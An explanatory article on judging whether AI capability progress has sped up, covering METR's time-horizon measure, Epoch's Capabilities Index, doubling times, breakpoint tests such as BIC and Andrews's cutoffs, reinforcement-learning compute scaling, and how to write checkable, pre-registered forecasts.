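# Judging whether an AI capability trend is sustained, and recording forecasts before the outcome is known

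## How AI progress is measured and what a forecast claims

A capability trend is the path over time of a stated measure of what the best AI systems can do, and its pace is the slope of that path. Researchers estimate the pace by plotting scores against release dates and fitting a line, which they extend to guess how later models will score. When a new model scores well above the line, progress may have sped up, the model may be a single large step on an otherwise unchanged path, or its measured score may be too high. On release day, nobody can tell from the chart which explanation is right.

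In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored above a trend that ran back to 2019. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that a margin this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred (p = 0.006), but they concluded only that the recent trend may be faster. Understanding their caution requires knowing how such scores are produced and how much error they carry.

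### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

For the first version of the measure METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours. METR paid professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and took the geometric mean of the successful times; where it had no usable human time, researchers estimated one. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. To these results METR fits a curve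 for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

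A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do. People often mistake it for the time an AI can work alone, as METR (2026) notes in a post on the measure's limitations. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times used to rate difficulty are for someone new to the job, such as a freelancer. A model with a two-hour horizon can also have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

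Any single horizon is a rough estimate. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, with 228 tasks, and estimated the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The choice of tasks accounts for most of that width. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under 12 hours on the full suite, but when METR (2026) excluded the publicly available tasks in a March check, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few research-engineering tasks on which the model had done very well.

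The slope of the trend is less uncertain than the individual time horizons. If the suite's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon rises together, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation and found that the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in those times, however, could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

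That reassurance applies only to re-analysis of the same tasks. When version 1.1 changed the tasks, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

### Doubling times and the logarithmic scale

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, the horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300. On a linear axis, nearly all of that history lies flat along the bottom, and steady doubling looks like a sudden jump at the right-hand edge. On a logarithmic axis, equal ratios span equal distances, so growth with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line and a change of pace appears as a bend. METR therefore fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, and the doubling time is the number of days the fitted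 horizon takes to double.

A doubling time of d days converts into a yearly growth factor as follows:

yearly factor = 2^(365/d)

Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days for 2019 to 2025, which is 1.76 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of 3.4. Their confidence interval of 166 to 240 days translates into factors from 4.6 down to 2.9. For models released since 2024, METR's version 1.1 gave 89 days: 4.1 doublings a year, or a factor of 17. (In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so the corrected doubling time should be somewhat longer.)

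On a logarithmic axis, a trend's pace is its number of doublings per year. The trend that doubles every 89 days has 2.3 times the pace of the one that doubles every 207 days, but its yearly growth factor is five times as large. The ratios differ because the yearly factor grows exponentially with pace, so doubling the pace squares the factor.

A straight line on this axis also represents steady progress only if each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. According to METR's figures, the best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between late 2023 and early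 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in that period may come from the scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, takes a different route. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and most benchmarks wear out within a few years as the best models approach full marks. The index joins many of them into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which they adapted from item response theory, the statistics behind many human examinations. In that theory the probability that a candidate solves an item depends on the candidate's ability minus the item's difficulty. The index applies the same kind of curve to a model's average score on a whole benchmark:

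score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If α is 1, the expected score is 73% for a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty and 27% for one a unit below. The curve flattens further from the benchmark's difficulty, so scores near 0% or 100% hardly distinguish one model from another.

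Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI later raised the number of benchmarks to 41. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be placed on the same scale because models released between them were scored on both older and newer benchmarks.

The fit does not determine the index's zero point or the size of its unit, so Epoch AI sets both by convention, scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rate in points per year therefore means little by itself, but the ratio between two rates is meaningful. The index can be plotted without taking logarithms. When Epoch launched it, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady trend is a straight line both on a chart of the index and on a logarithmic chart of the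 horizon.

The uncertainty in Epoch's scores is harder to state than METR's. Ho and colleagues set each model's error bar by changing its estimated capability until the overall fit became 5% worse. The bars show how sensitive the fit is to each estimate, but they don't give a probability that the true value lies inside. Because Epoch fits everything jointly, new results can slightly shift the scores of old models. For the trend, the paper gives a central estimate of 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about a fifth either way, much like METR's interval for its long-run trend.

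Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a simplification. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that includes images. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability is evenly spaced like a thermometer's scale. A claim of "twice the pace" assumes even spacing, and Fithian's result shows that one stretch of METR's scale is not evenly spaced.

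Both measures also lean towards work that a computer can grade. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is an attempt to widen the range of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks there than extrapolated benchmark trends imply. A finding about the pace of progress therefore applies to the measure used, and doesn't establish how fast AI is improving at ordinary work.

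### Why so few models count

For these trends, a frontier model is one that scores higher than every earlier model on the measure in use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found a speed-up on three of four measures, reports that earlier work by both Epoch and METR kept only these models by default. Other models are excluded because developers also release small, cheap models that were never meant to lead, and including them would let product decisions affect the slope of the trend.

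Measuring the trend only on frontier models leaves few data points. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models for the whole period from 2019 to 2025 and only seven for 2024 and 2025, so they reported low confidence in the later trend. METR's version 1.1 re-estimated 14 models, 11 of which had set records.

With so few points, one measurement error can look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose seven record-setting models arrive two months apart and the true horizon doubles every four months. If the last model's horizon is measured at twice its true value, which is well within METR's error bars, the fitted doubling time drops from 4 months to 3.3, and progress seems to have sped up by a fifth. Selection makes overestimates more likely, because a model joins the list by scoring high.

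Analysts must also decide whether unreleased models belong on the list. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that public models alone can be read as showing a steady pace with a single step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but he argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. METR had access to those internal models and estimates that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

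### What a forecast claims

Developers need to judge how fast AI is progressing because some of their safety policies depend on it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic's progress has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's policy. Forecasters' dates shift by years depending on which pace they assume. Kwa and colleagues put the arrival of a one-month horizon around mid-2029 on the long-run trend, but on the 2024–2025 trend half of the probability falls in 2027 or even late 2026. If a government takes two years to bring in a rule, horizons would grow about twelvefold in that time at a 207-day doubling time, and nearly three-hundredfold at 89 days.

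All of them ask about the future, and an answer is useful only if someone can check it later. A forecast claim has five parts, illustrated here with the one-month forecast.

| Part | What it fixes | The one-month forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The measure, and whose score on it | 50% time horizon of the best AI system on software tasks |
| Threshold | The value that it must reach | One month of work, or 167 hours |
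| Window | The period in which it must do so | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 |
| Probability | How likely the forecaster thinks this is | 80%, if the trend continues and carries over to real work |
| Resolution criteria | The written rules that decide whether the forecast came true | Left open: which task suite counts, and who runs it |

The last row is the part of this forecast that people would dispute. METR's suite in early 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours, so that version could not settle the dispute. The window is also less firm than it looks, because the paper's introduction gives the later end as mid-2031.

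"Progress has sped up" is hard to prove false, but it can be turned into a testable forecast in the same way. For example, someone might say with 70% confidence that record-setting models released in 2027 will raise the ECI at least 1.5 times as fast as in 2024 to 2026, based on the scores Epoch publishes on a named day.

Pre-registration means making a dated record of a claim, and of how it will be tested, before anyone knows the outcome. The record lets other people check that the forecaster did not choose the measure, the window or the threshold after seeing the result. Epoch's study of acceleration compared eight candidate curves, mainly by how well they predicted scores up to six months ahead. Epoch reported that it had chosen the six-month mark beforehand, but a dated public record would have let readers confirm this.

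## One-off jumps, temporary bursts and lasting changes of pace

The claim that progress has sped up can mean at least five patterns of change, which lead to very different scores a year later. Anyone who wants to test the claim must first say which pattern they mean.

Noise is chance variation or measurement error that puts a model's score off the trend line when the pace has not changed. A one-off jump raises the level of the trend but doesn't change its later pace. A burst is a temporary increase in pace, after which the old pace returns. A lasting change of pace is a new slope that has held over a stated period without returning to the old one. In a compounding acceleration, the pace keeps rising, so no single slope describes it.

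One equation covers all of these except compounding:

y(t) = a + b × t + J × s(t) + g × m(t) + e

Here y(t) is the best model's score at time t in years, a is the starting level, b is the old pace and e is the error. T is the breakpoint, the date at which the trend may change. The switch s(t) is 0 before T and 1 afterwards, so J is the size of a jump. The clock m(t) is 0 until T, rises by 1 per year for D years, then stays at D. While it rises, the pace is b + g, so the slope ratio is (b + g) / b.

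| Pattern | Jump J | Extra pace g | Duration D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 0 | None |
| One-off jump | Above 0 | 0 | None |
| Burst | 0 | Above 0 | Ends within the stated period |
| Lasting change of pace | 0 | Above 0 | At least the whole stated period |

Real episodes can combine these patterns, and the extra pace can even be negative. If a developer spends next year's training budget on this year's model, the score jumps and then rises more slowly than before until it is back on the old trend line. After a jump of 6 points on a trend of 14 points a year, progress at half the usual pace would bring the score back to that line in about ten months.

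Compounding acceleration requires g to keep growing, and it is hard to detect early. Suppose the pace starts at 14 points a year and rises smoothly, doubling every year. The best score is then only 1.4 points above the old trend line after six months and 6.2 points above it after a year. If the pace had instead doubled once at the start, the score would be 7 points above the line after six months and 14 after a year. The compounding path stays below the single-doubling path for about 22 months, then exceeds it by a growing margin. Ho and colleagues focused on detecting a single breakpoint and acknowledge that real accelerations may be more continuous.

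### Telling a jump from a faster pace

Suppose the old pace was 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI gives for the ECI since September 2024, and a new model scores 6 points above that trend line. A one-off jump of 6 points would explain the lead. So would a pace that doubled five months earlier, because five months at an extra 14 points a year add 5.8 points. The table gives the true lead over the old line in both cases, and also for a burst of doubled pace that lasts six months in total.

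| Pattern | At release | 3 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 (6 measured) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-off jump | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Six-month burst | 5.8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lasting doubling | 5.8 | 9.3 | 12.8 | 19.8 |

After a one-off jump, the best score should rise at its usual pace, gaining another 3.5 points in three months. If the pace has doubled, the score should gain 7 points in that time. The predicted gains differ by 3.5 points after three months and by 7 after six.

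Epoch AI's 90% intervals for its newest record-setting models extend about 3 points either way. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The measured gain from one model to the next includes both models' errors, which combine to about 4 points if they are independent (the square root of 3² + 3²). The predictions differ by less than that at three months. Someone who picks whichever prediction is closer to the measured gain would be wrong about a quarter of the time after three months and about 9% of the time after six. These error rates are too low, since they assume that a record-setting model arrives on schedule and that only measurement error moves scores off the trend.

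If the 6 points were pure noise, there would be no new record for about five months, because models on the old trend line would need that long to match the inflated score.

After the six-month burst, the real trend stays 7 points above the old line, because both then rise at 14 points a year. Those 7 points equal half a year of progress at the old pace. In general, if progress runs at r times the old pace for D years, every later milestone arrives (r − 1) × D years earlier. A milestone five years away at the old pace arrives after four and a half years if the doubling lasts six months, and after two and a half if it never stops.

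Once a burst has ended, it is hard to distinguish from a one-off jump of similar size by scores alone, but for most forecasts the difference doesn't matter. Confusing a burst that is still running with a lasting change is a more serious mistake. While the burst continues, the two produce identical scores, so curve-fitting can't separate them. An analyst has to wait, or find out what caused the faster pace and ask whether that cause can continue.

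### Reinforcement learning from a small base

The 2024 speed-up is the main test case. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a slope ratio of 1.9 on the ECI from April 2024 and 1.4 on METR's time horizon from October 2024. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

Developers train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Both stages use compute, meaning computer calculation, but reinforcement learning used very little at first.

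Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from 2025, argues that the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing from a small base and could not keep up its early pace. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute for this stage as o1, which had come out four months earlier. At that rate, compute for reinforcement learning would grow a thousandfold in a year. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, used an estimated 6 × 10²³ operations for this stage, at a cost of around $1 million. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations in total, and tenfold growth every four months would close that gap in about nine months. After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, as OpenAI's published charts suggest, progress from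 reinforcement learning would then slow to a fifth of its former rate.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord calculated how expanding reinforcement learning affects the total cost of training. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pre-training. When the two stages use equal compute, a tenfold increase raises it from 2 to 11 times, so training costs 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord estimated that November that developers had already expanded reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. A second millionfold increase would multiply those costs by a million. He saw room for another tenfold or hundredfold increase before growth stopped being cheap.

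He also estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on a competition-mathematics benchmark from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Letting the model reason 100 times longer on each question has the same effect, but the extra reasoning costs money every time the model is used.

Ord and Epoch AI both described a burst, though possibly a long one. Two years at 1.9 times the old pace would leave progress permanently 1.8 years ahead of the old trend.

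The dates don't fit this account perfectly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that a fitted break falls around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September, and that several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend. But breakpoint dates are rough, and the October date for METR's measure fits much better. Epoch AI's comparison of model types also supports reasoning as the cause, since the best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. Part of the gap between the two types may reflect where developers put their effort once reasoning models took the lead.

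Compute may also matter less than the argument assumes. Epoch AI itself allowed that better data or algorithms might explain most of the gains so far, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slows. Critics of Ord add that extra reasoning time cannot replace training on hard tasks, because an older model's score levels off however long it runs. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning lets models make good use of much longer reasoning, but he argues that this raises costs because developers must pay for the longer reasoning every time a model is used. Whether this cost slows progress depends on how much customers will pay for longer tasks and how quickly the price of a given level of capability falls.

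So far the scores show no return to the old pace. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At the pre-2024 pace of about 8 points a year, the best score in June 2026 would have been near 157, below the bottom of Fable 5's interval. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has even risen.

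Ord could still be right about reinforcement learning. Its contribution may have shrunk while larger models, better data or longer reasoning made up the difference. He had also allowed for one or two more steps. But an analyst who expects a burst to end because one cause is running out also has to show that no other cause will replace it.

### Four signals from early 2026

The question came up again in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview only two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd looked for evidence in benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute. He concluded that an acceleration might have begun, but it was too early to tell.

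Whether Mythos was ahead of trend on benchmarks depended on the index. On Anthropic's own index, the AECI, it represented about six months of progress in two, a slope ratio of three. Outside analysts estimated its score on Epoch's scale at about 161, which was on trend. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (work in which a model takes many steps by itself), so he gave it more weight. A commenter on his post pointed out that the 161 was converted from Anthropic's figures. The two results were therefore different readings of the same data, and Mythos could be far ahead of Anthropic's own trend and still on the industry's, because Anthropic had been behind.

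Todd considered four explanations for the result. First, if it was a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals, later models should show no faster pace. Second, if Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute, it had brought future progress forward and could not keep increasing compute at that rate. Mythos cost about five times as much, which suggests a much larger model. Third, models might be acquiring general skills in planning and correcting errors, which would make each further increase in task length easier to achieve. (The same commenter doubted this, because mastering tasks that take several weeks does not enable a junior programmer to direct a project of several years.) Fourth, AI tools might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they now progressed three times as fast, which would be the start of a feedback loop. Todd thought the fluke and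 the large training run were the most plausible explanations, but did not rule out the others.

One test he proposed was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend on the ECI. Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June are 1.3 and 0.3 points above a line that rises 14 points a year from GPT-5.4 Pro in March. Both gaps are well within the error.

Todd prefers revenue to other measures because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. When two companies grow at different steady rates, the growth rate of their combined revenue always rises, because the faster-growing company makes up an increasing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's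 share was rising. Suppose one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, starting at a tenth of its size, grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Progress at the capability frontier can speed up for the same reason when a developer that is improving faster takes the lead.

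Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep up its tenfold growth once it supplied most of the total. Its revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold growth. He thought this pace was unsustainable because there was not enough compute to serve the demand.

The evidence on productivity came mostly from Anthropic's own staff. In February, its researchers' median estimate was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos, the geometric mean of their estimates was four times. Todd doubted that the gains were this large, because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, judging that the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions made it weak evidence about overall risk. Ryan Greenblatt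 of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the true gain at about 1.6 times.

Productivity gains also speed up progress less than proportionally, because research needs compute as well as labour. Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity speeds up progress about 1.2-fold, and Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double it. Both estimates fit a rule in which the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to the power 0.39. Under that rule, tripling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 17-fold, far more than anyone at Anthropic reported. This is the best evidence in the review against a feedback loop as the explanation for Mythos, and it holds even if staff reported their own productivity gains accurately.

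The price of compute is a less direct signal. If AI systems can do valuable work and chips are scarce, the rent for a chip should rise towards the value of that work. Todd put the rent of an H100, a widely used AI chip, at about $2 an hour and estimated that one chip can run about ten workers of GPT-5's ability, while an American office worker earns about $50 an hour. Compute prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but in the four months before he wrote they rose by 30%, leaving them about 46% above the old trend. The rise might be the start of a new trend or a temporary effect of the sudden popularity of Anthropic's coding tools. Either way, it reflects demand for existing models, so it could continue for some time even if capabilities stopped improving.

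### When the scale has no natural unit

The analysis so far assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the index. Critics object that capability has no natural unit. If they are right, the scores only rank the models, and the shape of the trend depends on the choice of scale.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out less than three months apart. METR's central estimate of the time horizon rose by about 400 minutes between them, more than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. On a logarithmic scale, that increase is a little over one doubling. On the ECI, the two models differ by 5 points.

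The ECI avoids that absurdity, but its spacing between models depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, under which a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. Other curves could fit the benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently.

A more specific version of the objection concerns the bend of 2024. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If these benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, and the fitted slopes don't fully correct for this, steady progress would look like a speed-up as models moved onto the new benchmarks. METR's suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones, so a similar distortion could occur as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. If both measures are distorted in this way,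 their agreement is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it appears.

Comparing developers' trends can distinguish such a distortion from a real change of pace. The distortion occurs at a particular score, so every developer's trend should bend when it reaches that score, even if some reach it a year later than others. If the whole industry changes how it trains its models, the trends should instead bend at about the same date, whatever the scores.

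Some claims remain true under any change of scale that keeps the models in the same order. These include which model is best, the date on which a model first passed a stated score, and how developers' speeds compare over the same stretch of the scale. For example, if one developer took four months to go from 150 to 155 on the ECI and another took eight, the first was twice as fast over that stretch on every such scale.

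An abrupt change of pace survives a smooth change of scale. Let f be any smooth, rising function that converts old scores into new ones. By the chain rule, the pace on the new scale is f′(y) times the pace on the old one. The score y is the same just before and just after the breakpoint, so f′(y) cancels and the ratio of the slopes there is the same on both scales. Only a scale with a kink, such as one where two sets of tasks join, can create or hide the bend. In practice, analysts have to measure each slope over a year or more, and f′(y) may drift in that time, so a measured ratio of 1.9 could be different on another scale.

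Compounding acceleration, by contrast, depends on the choice of scale. A gradual upward curve on one scale can be a straight line on another, so "the pace keeps rising" has a definite meaning only for a specified scale. A forecast that the ECI will rise by 28 points in a year can still be judged true or false without settling which scale is best, because it concerns the published index. If it comes true, the index will have risen twice as fast as before, but we still won't know whether capability did too.

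## Finding a change of pace in past data

Scores never fall exactly on a line, so a bent line will fit almost any chart of past progress a little better than a straight one. To conclude that the pace changed, an analyst has to show that the bend improves the fit by more than chance scatter alone would explain.

### Comparing a straight line with a bent one

The analyst starts by fitting both lines. A straight line has two parameters, its starting level and its pace. A bent line has four: the starting level, the pace before the breakpoint, the pace after it, and the date of the breakpoint. For each line, the analyst picks the values that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared gaps between the scores and the line.

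The bent line can never lose this contest, because a bent line with two equal slopes is a straight line. The analyst therefore has to penalise its extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this as follows, where n is the number of data points and k the number of parameters:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

The line with the lower BIC is preferred. With 12 points, two extra parameters add 2 × ln(12), or 4.97, to the bent line's total. To offset that, the first term has to fall by more than 4.97, which requires the squared error to fall by 34%. With 17 points, a fall of 28% is enough, and with 30 points, 20%. A common alternative, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), adds 2 per parameter instead of ln(n), so a smaller fall in error is enough to favor the bent line.

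### The cost of searching for the date

BIC treats the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, but an analyst who can put the bend anywhere has many chances to fit noise. If the true trend is straight and the analyst picks one date in advance, adding a bend there to a fit of 12 points would cut the squared error by a third or more about 6% of the time. An analyst who tries every date and reports the best will find such a cut more often, because it only has to appear at one of them.

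In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993), the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how much stricter the test should be. The usual test statistic divides the squared error that the bend removes by the remaining squared error per degree of freedom. For a date named in advance, a value above 3.84 occurs by chance 5% of the time in a large sample. For the best date in a search through the middle of the record, the 5% cutoff rises to about 9. Andrews derived his cutoffs for large samples without a trend, so they are only a rough guide for capability scores. A better check is to generate thousands of artificial records from a straight line with realistic scatter, search each one for its best bend, and count how many of those bends look as good as the one in the real data.

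### Epoch AI's first estimate

Epoch AI compared the two lines using ECI scores up to December 2025. To reach further back, it included older models with as few as three benchmark scores. This gave it 149 models over four years, 17 of which set records. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The pace was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

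| Fit | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Bent line | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch converts the BIC gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the scores are 5.7 times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. Someone who had thought a straight line four times as likely as a bend would now favour the bend by 1.4 to 1.

The table implies that the bend cut the squared error by about 42%, when 28% would have been enough. The test statistic is about 10, far above the cutoff for a date chosen in advance but only a little above Andrews's cutoff for a date found by searching. The bent line's BIC lead also shrinks if the breakpoint counts for more, falling from 3.4 to 0.6 when it counts as two parameters. When it counts as three, the straight line is ahead.

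Epoch also drew 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models and refitted both lines to each. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the slope ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and for the breakpoint from March 2023 to August 2024. Resampling shows how much the result depends on particular models, but not how often data from a straight trend would favor a bent line this strongly.

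The old pace is less certain than the new one, because only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the breakpoint and their scores don't lie close to a line. The best score rose from 104.0 in December 2021 (Gopher, from DeepMind) to 118.6 in March 2022 (GPT-3.5) and 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4). It then rose by less than a point in the year to Claude 3 Opus. The old pace is 10 points a year if measured from Gopher to Claude 3 Opus, but 4 if measured from GPT-3.5, which came out only three months after Gopher. The new pace is faster than either, so it is more certain that the pace increased than by how much.

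Epoch warned that many of the early scores have very wide error bars, but said that dropping models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. It had not tested whether a smooth upward curve would fit better than a sharp bend.

### Predicting scores the curve has not seen

In an April 2026 study, Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted later scores, instead of penalising parameters. A curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict badly, so this method penalises needless complexity without a penalty formula.

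Epoch AI used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each, where y is the score and t the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
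| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Differs between reasoning and other models, which also start from different levels |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one breakpoint if BIC prefers it | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
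| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch tested the curves with an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted all later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. The tests started in January 2024 for METR's series, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. At each step Epoch measured the typical error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It ranked the curves by their six-month error, a measure it says it chose in advance. Six months is long enough to count as a forecast but short enough to leave several windows to test.

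Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. In one it kept only record-setters, and in another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the other two it gave each day a score, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a line between records, so that frequent releases would not look like fast progress. To see which rankings were close, Epoch dropped one data point at a time, or a tenth of the days, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

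Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index sped up relative to a single line fitted from 2023. The reasoning split predicted best across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several upward-curving alternatives predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. Epoch also could not tell whether the pace changed once or is still rising.

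WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch offers two explanations. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted this setting. The data also cover only about a year of models from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that sped up focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch therefore warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

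Testing on later data, even with the six-month rule, guards against badly chosen parameters but can't undo hindsight in the choice of curves. Epoch included the reasoning split because everyone knew by 2026 that reasoning models had arrived, but nobody fitting curves in June 2024 would have put it on the list. Nearly all the test periods also fall after the same event, so they amount to one episode of acceleration rather than dozens of independent trials.

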